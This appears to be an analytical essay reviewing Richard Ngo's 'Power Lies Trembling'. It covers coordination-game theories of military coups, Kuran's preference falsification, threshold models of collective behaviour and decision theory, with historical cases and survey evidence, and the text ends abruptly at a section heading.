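# Richard Ngo's "Power Lies Trembling" and the idea that power rests on shared expectations

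## The essay and its model of military coups

"Power Lies Trembling" is an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, posted in early 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where much writing about AI safety first appears. Ngo worked on alignment and governance at DeepMind and, from 2021 to 2024, at OpenAI, and is now independent. His team at OpenAI focused on forecasting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems, according to the podcast Manifold. The essay is a review of three books, and AI hardly comes up in it. The first book is Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups by a political scientist now at the U.S. Naval War College. The others are Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), on why people hide their political opinions, and Søren Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling* (1843), on faith.

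Ngo argues that rulers hold power largely because people expect one another to obey. A soldier or an official may loathe the government but gain nothing by defying it alone, so a ruler whom almost nobody wants can stay for decades. Such a ruler can also fall suddenly, because once people begin to expect disobedience from one another, each has a reason to disobey at once. Ngo finds this mechanism in Singh's account of military coups, where it is easiest to see, and uses Kuran's work to extend it to political opinion in general. He turns last to Kierkegaard, to discuss how a person should act when success depends on what others believe that person will do.

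The essay's argument relies on some game theory. In a coordination game, each person does best by choosing what the others choose, as with driving on the left or the right. An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing their behaviour alone. Everybody driving on the left and everybody driving on the right are both equilibria, and nothing in the game itself favours either. An equilibrium is stable if small disturbances die out. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Every officer in a garrison may privately think the general is finished, but this isn't common knowledge if none of them knows that the rest think so too. A Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is the option people converge on without agreement because each expects the others to pick it. For example, two friends who lose each other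 in a strange city may both head for the main railway station.

Kim Yi Dionne, reviewing Singh's book for Good Authority in 2015, traced much of its argument to the political scientist Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which Singh applied to coups.

### Three ways to think about a coup

Singh argues that officers mostly want to join whichever side is going to win, so their expectations about other officers matter more than their own preferences. This view competes with two older ones. The first treats a coup as a kind of election, in which people side with the plotters if they are unhappy enough with the ruler, and the plotters win if enough people do. The second treats it as a battle, which the plotters win by striking secretly and fast at the "nervous system" of the state. The best-known statement of this second view is Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*.

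| | Election | Battle | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely targets | Places from which plotters can reach the undecided | Command posts, communications, the ruler in person | Symbols of control, such as the parliament and the palace |
| Use of broadcasts | To argue that the old regime deserved to fall | To direct friendly units and cut off hostile ones | To announce that the coup has already won |
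| Unpopular rulers | Fall quickly | Last while their forces are stronger | Last while everyone expects everyone else to obey |

In Singh's account, officers act only partly out of self-interest. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), a podcast interview, he described officers who preferred one side but backed the other as it began to win, because they feared dragging the country into civil war. He said they are haunted by the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of a coup that neither succeeded nor failed outright.

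### Two officers

An example with invented numbers shows how far expectation can outweigh preference. Two officers must each decide, without talking to the other, whether to join a coup or stay with the government. An officer gains 2 points if both choose the side he prefers, gains 1 if both choose the other side, and loses 5 if they choose different sides.

Suppose an officer prefers the government and thinks the other man will join the coup with probability *p*. His expected payoff is *p* − 5(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 5, if he joins and 2(1 − *p*) − 5*p*, or 2 − 7*p*, if he stays loyal. Joining is better when 13*p* is more than 7, so he joins against his own wishes once *p* is above 7/13, about 54%. An officer who prefers the coup compares 7*p* − 5 with 1 − 6*p*, and joins once *p* is above 6/13, about 46%.

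The two men disagree completely about who should govern, and the disagreement moves their decisions by eight percentage points. A rumour that takes *p* from 40% to 60% flips both of them. Two loyalists can carry out a coup that neither wants, and two men who detest the government can go on serving it, each waiting for the other. Both outcomes are equilibria. (Where the officers' preferences differ, game theorists know this as the "battle of the sexes": both players want to end up together but disagree about where. Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist who discussed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that Singh builds his formal model on it.)

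Preference matters less as the penalty for a mismatch grows. If the penalty is *c* instead of 5, the gap between the two thresholds is 1/(3 + 2*c*), which is a third when *c* is 0 and about one hundredth when *c* is 50. Singh's model should therefore work best for coups, since few mistakes are worse for an officer than choosing the losing side. But a strong enough preference still matters. With the penalty at 5, a loyalist who values a shared loyal side at 20 instead of 2 holds out until *p* passes 81%. An officer who would rather die for the government than serve the plotters stays loyal whatever the others do, so he is not in a coordination game. Sutton (2016), in a review that shares the book's title, *Seizing Power*, pointed out that the model needs both factions to care more about avoiding bloodshed within the army than about their own interests and beliefs.

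### Making a fact

If expectations decide whether a coup succeeds, plotters should spend their first hours shaping them. Singh calls this making a fact, by which he means creating a public belief that the coup has succeeded, which then makes it succeed. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, an interview after the failed coup attempt in Turkey in July 2016, he said that plotters first create doubt that the government is in charge, then announce that they are. Commanders who think the new junta is in control support it and suppress its opponents, and the announcement, which was false when it was broadcast, becomes true. Broadcasting works well for this because every listener knows that the others are listening. Singh said in the same interview that Twitter spreads information very well but "spreads it privately".

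Ghana's coup of 24 February 1966 is a clear example. Shortly before dawn, Colonel Kotoka read a statement over the radio saying that the military and the police "have taken over the government of Ghana today" (Dowse, *Military Police Rule*). They did not yet have full control. According to Kwame Nkrumah, who was not a neutral witness because he was the president being deposed, only eight of the 124 men sent to seize the radio station got through, and the presidential guard was still fighting nearby when Kotoka spoke (Modern Ghana, *Aftermath of the February 24, 1966 Coup. Nkrumah Description of events*). Nkrumah called the announcement "premature", but on Singh's theory it was well timed, and the coup succeeded.

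Ngo observes that such a claim can work without convincing anybody. An officer who is sure the broadcast is a lie still has to ask whether the commander across town believed it. If he thinks there is a 60% chance that the commander has joined the coup, then by the arithmetic above he should join too. Even if he knows that the commander isn't fooled either, the commander may think the first officer was fooled, and may be about to join for that reason. This reasoning stops only if the disbelief is common knowledge, and an officer alone in his barracks has no way to make it so.

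Meetings can serve the same purpose as radio. In the version Ngo takes from Singh, a few confident people open a gathering of generals by declaring for the coup and then ask whether anyone objects. Nobody wants to object first, and each general takes the others' silence for consent. They all come to believe that the group supports the coup, even if most of them opposed it when they sat down. Anyone who later tries to rally opposition has to argue against what everyone saw the group accept. Speed also helps, because a coup looks less certain to succeed the longer it takes.

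### The evidence

Singh drew on about 300 hours of interviews with coup participants, most of them in Ghana, and on a dataset of 471 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2000. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) puts the number of successful attempts at 238, about half. Singh sorted the plotters into three groups by rank: the top, mostly generals; the middle, from majors to colonels, who command the fighting units; and the bottom, from enlisted men to captains. Coups with higher-ranking ringleaders were more likely to succeed.

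Albrecht and colleagues provide newer data on 477 coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, and all other officers 29%. The dataset divides officers by political position rather than rank, so the figures are relevant to Singh's finding but do not replicate it. For example, it counts Colonel Nasser of Egypt as an outsider in the 1952 coup and as an insider in the 1954 coup, when he sat on the ruling junta.

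The meaning of the pattern is less certain. Singh attributes it to credibility, since other officers believe generals who announce that a coup has won, and generals can call meetings. Sutton objects that higher rank may simply bring more force. Singh's reading has some support, because by his own definitions the middle ranks command troops directly, so a pure contest of force ought to favour them. But a general can give a colonel orders. Singh could answer that orders work only while the colonel expects everyone else to follow them, but he would then be assuming the theory that the statistics were supposed to test.

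The second piece of statistical evidence is that successful coups tend to follow other successful coups. Singh argues that this happens because officers use the outcome of the last attempt to predict the outcome of the current one. Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge, doubts that officers would hold earlier plotters' failures against a new leader whom the army respects. A persistently weak state could also produce a run of successful coups, even if expectations played no part. Sutton's complaint that the quantitative case rests on only these two correlations seems fair.

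The interviews provide more direct evidence. Most of the Ghanaian officers told Singh that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took, according to *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017). Yet Singh is wary of what officers say about their motives. He told Democracy Paradox that some plotters convincingly blamed an elected leader's abuses for driving them to act, but he then discovered that they had begun plotting years before. An officer who joined the winning side also has good reason to remember doing it to save lives. The bloodlessness of most coups is better evidence because it doesn't depend on officers' accounts of their motives, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a coup as a battle.

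Orbach, a historian of the German and Japanese armies, also criticizes Singh's sample because it begins in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and because seven of the eight cases Singh studied in depth come from a single country.

### Acheampong, Rawlings and Moscow

Ngo retells three of those cases. In 1978 practically all of Ghana's senior commanders wanted to remove the military ruler, General Acheampong, but meeting without him would have aroused suspicion. Acheampong then sent one of them a letter criticising the command structure. The recipient used it as a pretext for a series of meetings, which ended in a bloodless coup in Acheampong's office. The election model explains the outcome just as well, since so many generals wanted it, but it cannot explain the delay. The generals had had the motive and the means for some time, but lacked an occasion on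 which each could learn that the others were willing.

The second case needs correcting. Ngo presents Jerry Rawlings as a low-level soldier who took power with fewer than a dozen armed men, helped by a government that had advertised its own weakness when it broadcast warnings about him. Rawlings was only a flight lieutenant, but this was the coup of 31 December 1981, and he had already ruled Ghana. He led the Armed Forces Revolutionary Council, which overthrew the previous military regime in June 1979, according to a caption in The Strategy Bridge. That council had three former heads of state shot, including Acheampong, before it handed over to an elected government in September. By 1981 every soldier in Accra knew who Rawlings was and what he was capable of. His fame is consistent with the coordination model, since a famous rebel makes a better Schelling point than an obscure one. But it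 weakens the moral Ngo draws, that control of information can stand in for rank and firepower, because an unknown lieutenant with a dozen men might well have been arrested.

The plotters of the August 1991 coup in Moscow had nearly every advantage. Ngo calls them Soviet generals, though they also included the vice-president, the prime minister and the head of the KGB. They held the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, at his holiday house in Crimea, but failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Ngo says both men were on holiday, but Yeltsin was at a country house outside Moscow, having just returned from Kazakhstan. Yeltsin reached the Russian parliament and began making speeches, while his allies spread word that the junta was weak and its troops were deserting. In Orbach's account of the end, which closely matches Ngo's, the plotters became almost certain that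 their soldiers would disobey and called off the assault on the parliament at the last moment, and the coup collapsed soon after.

This is the strongest of the three cases, because the weaker side won by changing what the stronger side believed about itself. Singh's model does not fully explain it, however. Yeltsin had won a popular election two months earlier, which made the rumours of desertion easier to believe. Ngo also grants that if the plotters had caught Yeltsin in their first strike, there would have been no coordination game for him to win. He concludes that the three models probably describe complementary parts of the same events, which seems right and is more modest than Singh's position.

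### Where the model strains

Critics of Singh's theory cite the failed 2016 coup in Turkey. The plotters seized the state broadcaster and had a newsreader announce that they were in charge, as the theory would seem to recommend. Singh told On the Media that they did it badly. They shut down CNN Türk only after President Erdoğan had spoken on it, and their statement was anonymous. A general who shows his face on television is risking his life, so viewers can infer that he expects to win. Singh contrasts the plotters with King Juan Carlos of Spain, who defeated a coup in 1981 by appearing on television in uniform to oppose it.

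The answer is plausible, but it came after the event. A theory is hard to disprove if it can explain every failed broadcast as a badly made one, and Ngo admits that Singh makes few predictions in advance. Ngo himself predicts that radio will still matter for coups in developing countries even where most people get their news elsewhere, because a few fixed channels create common knowledge better than the internet does. Orbach draws nearly the opposite lesson from Turkey, that in a country with many channels no single broadcast can decide the outcome and both sides will have to compete in the open. Ghana's 1967 coup attempt poses a different problem for the theory. Singh holds that the plotters nearly succeeded because confusion kept senior officers from resisting, but Rabinowitz points out in The Strategy Bridge that the coup collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

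Orbach's best examples concern ideology, which Singh's account leaves little room for. On 20 July 1944, the German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army was with them. Once people knew Hitler was alive, this claim was no longer credible, because everyone assumed that ordinary soldiers would not move against him. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were starting to think that the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt, and no serious supporter could stay with the rebels.

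Both cases look to me like coordination games in which ideology had its effect by shaping expectations. Even an officer in Berlin who did not admire Hitler could be swayed by thinking that his men did. If so, ideology does matter, and the interesting question is where the expectations came from. Rabinowitz suspects that a regime's legitimacy comes logically before any message about who is winning. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, similarly argues that a country used to frequent bloodless coups needs a different analysis from one in which a coup is a complete break.

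Popular opinion raises the same difficulty. Singh claims that it does not decide coups, and Dionne concedes in a Good Authority review that surveys on military rule are a poor guide to how the public will receive a coup. Dionne had once argued that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed overwhelming public rejection of military rule, but changed position after Singh replied. Yet Singh also told Democracy Paradox that the 2011 uprisings in Tunisia and Egypt were both revolutions and coups, and that protesters often succeed because soldiers will not fire on them. A crowd filling the square outside the barracks is very good evidence to an officer of what his colleagues will do that night, which a survey is not.

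According to the definition Anderson quotes, Singh counts a coup as successful if it displaces the government for at least a week and puts a substantively different one in its place. Albrecht and colleagues require ten days. These definitions are sensible for studying how people seize power, but they don't cover how people keep it. The general who replaced Acheampong lasted less than a year. Rawlings survived repeated plots. *New Ghana putsch*, an NZPA-Reuter wire report from March 1983, describes the third attempt against him in five months, for which a radio speech had been prepared. Rabinowitz suggests that his popularity may be why some of the early attempts failed, but Singh does not examine those attempts.

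Ngo extends Singh's finding when he claims that unpopular rulers can last for years because everyone expects everyone else to obey. Officers in a coup choose sides once, within hours, under threat of death, while subjects of a settled government choose every day whether to obey, usually for smaller stakes. Their ruler has also had time to buy support and build a police force. By the two-officer calculation, private preferences matter more when the stakes are smaller, so the extension needs its own evidence.

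## Hidden opinions and sudden change

Ngo draws on the economist Timur Kuran to explain how people living under a settled government choose what to say about it in front of neighbours and colleagues. In *Private Truths, Public Lies*, Kuran distinguishes the preference a person conveys to others from his private preference, which is "what he would express in the absence of ..." (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). Preference falsification means publicly stating a preference other than the private one, as guests do when they praise a dinner they disliked. Kuran thinks that people also do it on almost every political question, and that some governments survive because of it.

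### What a person gains by speaking

In Kuran's theory, a person deciding what to say cares about which policy or government society ends up with (intrinsic utility), how others will treat him for his opinion (reputational utility), and whether he has spoken his mind (expressive utility). *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989), an earlier and more mathematical version of the theory, leaves out intrinsic utility because one voice among millions almost never changes the outcome. In that version, a person weighs only his reputation against his integrity.

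Suppose, using invented numbers, that a man expects a share *S* of the public to back the opposition. He gains 10*S* points of reputation by siding with the opposition or 10(1 − *S*) by siding with the government, and he loses *c* points if he lies about his preference. If he privately opposes the government, he speaks out once *S* passes (10 − *c*)/20. If he loses 2 points by lying, he waits until he expects 40% of the public to back the opposition. If he loses 6, he waits for 20%, and if he loses more than 10, he speaks out even if he expects no one else to. A man who privately supports the government and loses 2 points by lying stays publicly loyal until he expects 60% to back the opposition.

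If *c* were always zero, everyone would switch at 50%. Kuran attributes a similar view to the economist Gordon Tullock, whose theory of revolution gave integrity no weight. Kuran objects that some of the Shah of Iran's supporters held out at great risk even after he had fallen.

Later economists have asked why people punish each other for unpopular opinions. In Golman's *Acceptable Discourse*, people treat opinions as signals of a person's values, and reward or punish those values. But people also follow a crowd because they think it knows something, as when diners in an unfamiliar restaurant let one person order. Rasmusen (1998), reviewing Kuran's book, complained that it mentions this process, known as an informational cascade, without fully connecting it to the three kinds of utility. The difference matters for Ngo's argument because people who conform out of fear still hold their old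 opinions and may act on them later, while people persuaded by the crowd have no hidden opinion to reveal.

### Long stability and sudden collapse

In one of Kuran's illustrations, a fifth of the population (weighted by influence) privately wants everything the opposition wants, yet nobody says so. Silence is an equilibrium because the first to speak would bear the full penalty alone. But if people came to expect just over 15% to oppose the government, enough of them would speak out to draw in others, until everyone publicly sided with the opposition. Discontent can therefore build up for years with no outward sign. In Kuran's model, it can start a revolution only if people also come to expect more opposition or the penalty for joining it falls.

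Kuran's main case is Iran. In a study from September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, the CIA judged his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. As late as December his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. Kuran thinks the Shah contributed to his own fall by easing repression, including restrictions on the press, because this let Iranians learn how many others opposed him.

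Kuran later applied the theory to Eastern Europe. In Leipzig, the centre of the East German protests, a few thousand people marched in late September 1989, about 70,000 on 9 October and roughly 300,000 by the end of the month. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. A few months later, 76% of East Germans polled said the peaceful revolution had surprised them completely, and only 5% said they had seen it coming.

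This fits Kuran's account well, but the collapse in 1989 also had another cause. The Soviet Union had made clear that it would not send in troops as it had in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Kuran's model can allow for this, because a smaller penalty for open opposition lowers everyone's threshold for joining it. Still, hidden opinion explains less of the collapse to the extent that Moscow's decision caused it.

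### What the segregation survey measured

Ngo, citing Kuran, writes that 18% of white Americans favoured segregation while 47% believed that most whites did. The figures probably come from a 1975 paper by the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman, who analysed survey answers from 1968. He probably used the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, which asked whether all, most, about half, less than half or none of the "white people in this area" favoured strict segregation. It then asked respondents whether they themselves favoured desegregation, strict segregation or "something in between".

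The wording weakens the comparison. A respondent in rural Mississippi who said that most local whites favoured segregation may have been right, whatever whites thought nationwide. Anyone who counted "in between" neighbours as segregationists would also have given a high estimate. The 18% is also a public preference, because it is what people were willing to tell an interviewer.

The misperception was probably still real. In a 1986 passage reproduced by the blog fickleears (2022), the political scientists Sniderman and Tetlock wrote that Americans often overestimated support for strict segregation by a factor of two or more. Segregationists overestimated how many people shared their view, and tolerant whites underestimated how many shared theirs.

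The date is a bigger problem for Ngo's use of the figures. He follows Kuran in arguing that segregation outlived white support for it because whites did not know that others had changed their minds. But Congress had already passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964, so if whites still misjudged one another in 1968, correcting that mistake cannot have been necessary for ending legal segregation.

### Threshold models

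Kuran's story is a special case of a threshold model, in which each person acts once a certain share of others are acting. Granovetter gave the standard version in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower. If a share *x* is acting now, the share acting in the next period is *F*(*x*). An equilibrium is a point where *F*(*x*) = *x*, so the share acting stays the same.

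An equilibrium is stable when the slope of *F* there is below 1 and unstable when it is above 1. Suppose the share of the population taking part rises four percentage points above the equilibrium. If the slope is 0.5, the share is two points above the equilibrium in the next period, then one, and the disturbance dies out. If the slope is 1.5, the four points become six, then nine, and the share moves further from the equilibrium.

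Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must riot before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which prompts the person with threshold 1 to join, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report "a crowd of radicals" in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the crowds are almost identical.

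The example is fragile because at every step exactly one more person is willing to join the riot. But Granovetter found a similar jump when he used a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds averaging 25. As he increased the spread, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passed roughly 12.2. Chance can have the same effect. If crowds of 100 form at random in a city where each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common, about half of them will produce no rioters or just one.

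Many situations have no tipping point. In *Social dynamics of bluetooth speakers*, the blogger dynomight worked through a case equivalent to one in which 10% of people always play music aloud in public, 20% never do, and the rest have evenly spread thresholds. Then *F*(*x*) = 0.1 + 0.7*x*, which has a single equilibrium at one third, so a third of the crowd ends up playing music whether it starts out noisy or silent.

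### Masks, coups and the five-point shift

Ngo explains this with graphs from Neyman's *Social behavior curves, equilibria, and radicalism* (2021). A social behaviour curve is a graph of *F*. In the face mask example, if 35% of people are wearing masks, about 50% will want to once they notice. That draws in more people, until the share settles at about 65%. But 25% is an unstable equilibrium, so if only 24% wear masks to begin with, the share falls to zero.

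Ngo's curve for a coup is S-shaped. Officers want so badly to be on the winning side that the only stable equilibria are total support and total opposition. Between them, the curve crosses the diagonal steeply, so a small change in expected support has a huge effect on actual support near the crossing and almost none elsewhere.

Neyman also considers an argument persuasive enough to lower everybody's threshold by five percentage points. Usually this wins over about 3% of the population. But if the curve was already close to the point where its lower equilibrium disappears, the same argument can raise support to about 85%, with half the population changing its behaviour. Withdrawing the argument afterwards would reduce support only slightly, because society has moved to a different equilibrium. Ngo concludes that the power of individuals to overturn a consensus, already familiar from history,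 "works in theory too". The model supports this, but Neyman drew the curves to illustrate a possibility and did not estimate them from data, so they cannot be used to predict whether a real five-point shift would win over 3% of the public or 50%.

### Looking for hidden opinions

The best evidence that misjudging others' opinions changes behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott gathered about 500 young married men in Riyadh, in groups of 30. In private, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure, then offered every man a choice between a gift card and a job-matching service for his wife. Of the men who had learned the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the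 rest. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives.

These large effects came from a single number, and they support Kuran on the point that an opinion survey cannot test. The researchers did not measure whether the couples' example changed anyone else's behaviour, so the experiment did not show a cascade.

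Recent American work finds a similar misperception. In an experiment reported by PsyPost, 1,001 adults gave their own views on fifteen statements about diversity and estimated how other Americans would respond. Average agreement with the favourable statements was about 82%, but participants guessed 55%, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Study Finds Americans Are Underestimating the Country’s Overall Support for Diversity* (2025). Kuran's theory could explain this gap in two ways. Supporters of diversity may voice their views less than their numbers would suggest, or some participants may have given the researchers the respectable answer while correctly suspecting that others do the same. There may also be no falsification. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) suggest that news media that often report discrimination and rarely report support for diversity could mislead candid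 people.

A list experiment can get closer to private opinion than a direct question. Researchers show one group a few harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. Nobody reveals which statements they agree with, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive one. Chapkovski and Schaub's *Solid Support or Secret Dissent?* (2022) found that 68% of Russian respondents supported the war in Ukraine when asked directly, compared with 53% in a list experiment. Carter, Carter and Schick's *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) found that approval of the Communist Party was above 90% when people were asked directly, but between 50% and 70% in list experiments.

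Both results suggest that many people hide their views, but they still put support for the government at half the population or more. However, Frye and colleagues, who used the same method to study Vladimir Putin's popularity, warned in 2023 that it can understate support even when nobody is hiding anything, perhaps because people undercount when a list is longer.

### Hong Kong

In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang, Yuchtman and Zhang (2019) tested the assumption on which every cascade depends, that people are more likely to join a protest when they expect more others to join. They asked more than 1,200 university students in Hong Kong whether they planned to join the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2016 and how many others they expected to go. The day before the march, they told a random subset how many of their fellow students were planning to attend, and afterwards they asked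 who had gone. Students who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to march, and students who learned it would be lower became more likely.

For these students, *F* slopes downward. A curve that only falls can cross the diagonal just once, so there is no tipping point or bandwagon. The obvious explanation is free riding, where a student stays home because he thinks the march will be big enough without him. If so, the students were acting as though their own attendance affected the outcome, an effect Kuran left out of his model as negligible. They may also have thought that joining a small march shows more commitment.

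This is a serious problem for Ngo's suggestion that everything may be a coordination game, but a smaller one for his account of coups. The annual march was legal and fairly safe in 2016, so students did not need a crowd to protect them, as people facing gunfire do. An officer who expects the other side to win also has no reason to think his help is more valuable if he stays on his current side. The response may even reverse within a single movement, with people seeking safety in numbers at first and leaving the work to others once the streets are full.

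In a follow-up by the same team and Bursztyn, paying students to attend the 2017 march made them more likely to attend in 2018, but only if enough of their classmates had also been paid. Hearing news about a crowd of strangers evidently affects people differently from having the company of friends.

### The dispute over affirmative action

Kuran argued in 1995 that white Americans overwhelmingly opposed "special privileges for blacks" but feared being called racist if they said so. On this reading, the civil rights era replaced one regime of preference falsification with another. Ngo agrees, and adds that the fear entrenched affirmative action until the recent rise of Donald Trump's movement. Lomasky, a philosopher who reviewed Kuran's book, considered the scarcity of open opposition to affirmative action one of its most illuminating examples.

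Secret ballots give this reading some support. California's voters banned racial preferences in public universities and employment in 1996, by about 55% to 45%. In 2020 they voted to keep the ban, although much of the state's political leadership wanted to lift it.

But the opposition was largely open. Politicians campaigned against affirmative action for decades, and white respondents told pollsters that they disliked racial preferences. Kuran could reply that people find it easier to be frank with a pollster than with a colleague. Poll answers also depend heavily on wording. Many people who reject "preferences" approve of "affirmative action programs", and someone can sincerely want more diversity while opposing quotas. Supporters of the policies see them as a remedy for discrimination and would reject Kuran's description of them as special privileges.

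The Supreme Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023, and Trump revoked the affirmative action requirement for federal contractors in 2025. Judges and a president can make such changes whether or not the public has been concealing its views, so the way the policies ended does not settle that question either.

### Explaining a cascade and predicting one

Ngo acknowledges that threshold models are very simple and lists four limits. They allow only support or opposition, although most people are noncommittal on most questions. Adding a third option can produce cycles that never settle. The models also ignore how strongly people hold a position. They ignore history too, so they predict the same future for a movement that has just grown to 35% and one that has just shrunk to 35%. Finally, they treat everybody alike, although people respond mostly to those around them.

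Granovetter had already simulated crowds in which friends counted for more than strangers. The crowd that had produced a riot of 100 now usually produced a single rioter, while the crowd that had produced one rioter rarely produced more than ten. The simple model is therefore least reliable in the cases that make it interesting, where small differences decide the outcome.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) questioned a different assumption, that people follow their thresholds exactly. They simulated crowds of 100 drawn from Granovetter's bell-shaped distribution at its critical spread. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everybody and the rest failed. When the simulated people made occasional mistakes, about 3% of the time on average, every crowd reached full participation within 25 steps, because somebody always joined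 early by accident and kept the cascade going. Crowds of ten remained hard to predict. Groups with too few natural instigators became harder to predict, because their cascades had reliably failed with exact thresholds, but now an accident could sometimes set one off.

A single missing person therefore matters less in a large crowd than Granovetter's example suggests. But Macy and Evtushenko knew the distribution of thresholds because they had chosen it, and nobody observing a real country knows the distribution there.

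Kuran makes this ignorance part of his theory. If people hide their opinions, revolutions will take everyone by surprise, then look inevitable afterwards because the grievances are now visible. This also makes the theory hard to test, since a quiet country may or may not be close to revolution. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don’t Tell Us*, described cascade models as one of the most influential ideas in the debate over the Arab Spring, which took place after the uprisings had begun.

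Kuran points out a further weakness in the evidence that emerges after a revolution. Once the old government has fallen, it is safer for people to say they always hated it. Yet his own evidence of hidden discontent in Iran comes partly from accounts written after the revolution.

A fair test would have to measure private opinion beforehand. List experiments can do this roughly, but they measure how many people are hiding a view, not how many others each person would need to see voicing it before doing the same. Neyman suggests asking people directly whether they would do something if their neighbours started doing it, but doubts they know themselves well enough to answer accurately.

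## How committed people and elites shape expectations

Ngo argues that even someone who knew his city's social behaviour curve would have trouble using it, because he is one of the people it describes. His neighbours try to predict him while he tries to predict them, and he constantly reveals how he makes decisions. Ngo therefore thinks people can't forecast what everyone else will do and then pick their best response. They have to look for a choice that would turn out well if many others made it at the same time. He concludes that causal decision theory is misleading in social life, and that people need evidential or functional decision theory instead.

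### Three decision theories

People who follow causal decision theory choose the act with the best expected effects. Those who follow evidential decision theory choose the act that would be the best news, so they also count whatever the act is a sign of, even if the act doesn't cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third approach in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which may be at work in several places at once, such as the heads of two people who reason alike. In their view, a person should ask which output of that function would have the best results.

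*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes how the three theories calculate expected utility differently. An evidential theorist conditions on the act as on any other evidence. A causal theorist intervenes on the act in a causal model, changing it while leaving its causes as they were. A functional theorist intervenes in a model that also includes logical links, so changing the function's output changes everything that depends on it.

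Yudkowsky and Soares compare causal, evidential and functional decision theory using two people who think exactly alike and must each cooperate or defect, in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal theorists defect because it earns them $1,000 more whatever the other person does, and they end up with $1,000 each. Evidential and functional theorists cooperate and get $1,000,000 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defends defecting on the ground that cooperating is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign the other person will cooperate but doesn't cause them to.

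The same disagreement arises over an uprising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking part in a successful uprising is worth 100, taking part in a failed one is worth −50, and staying home is worth 0. If the chance of success is *p*, joining is worth 100*p* − 50(1 − *p*), or 150*p* − 50, which is better than staying home when *p* is above one third. A man who puts the chance at 20% values joining at −20. A causal theorist in his position stays home, since one more person hardly changes the odds. But suppose his joining would be evidence that people like him are joining all over the city, and that the chance of success, given that he joins, is 40%. An evidential theorist in the same position then values joining at +10 and goes.

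### Are strangers' choices correlated enough?

A jump from 20% to 40% requires a fairly strong correlation. Suppose the uprising will succeed if the city is bold and fail if it is timid, and there is a 20% chance that the city is bold. By Bayes' rule, the man's joining raises this chance to 40% only if someone like him is about 2.7 times as likely to join in a bold city as in a timid one. For him just to break even, the ratio must be 2.

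That might be true of an ordinary citizen, but he already knows a good deal about himself. If the bold mood has reached him, he can feel it, and he should have taken the feeling into account when he arrived at 20%. Walking out of the door then tells him little that he didn't know. (Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and some use it to argue that evidential theorists should usually choose as causal theorists do.)

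Functional decision theory raises a different difficulty, which Ngo does not address when he recommends "either" theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that he has the lesion. A functional theorist smokes, because the lesion does not depend on anyone's reasoning. If a warm evening and a shared rumour make a whole city bold, the correlation between neighbours has a common cause, like the correlation between smoking and cancer. The functional theorist ignores it and stays home, as the causal theorist does. He goes only if enough of his neighbours are reasoning as he does, or are acting on accurate predictions of his reasoning.

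Yudkowsky and Soares allow for imperfect resemblance, and they claim functional decision theorists would form successful voting coalitions. But on the night of an uprising, people are thinking about their children or whether their friends are going, and few are asking which output of their decision function would be best. The example also assumes that staying home is worth nothing even if the uprising succeeds. The Hong Kong students who became less likely to march when they expected a bigger crowd may have felt they would share in any success even if they stayed home.

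### Commitment that others can see

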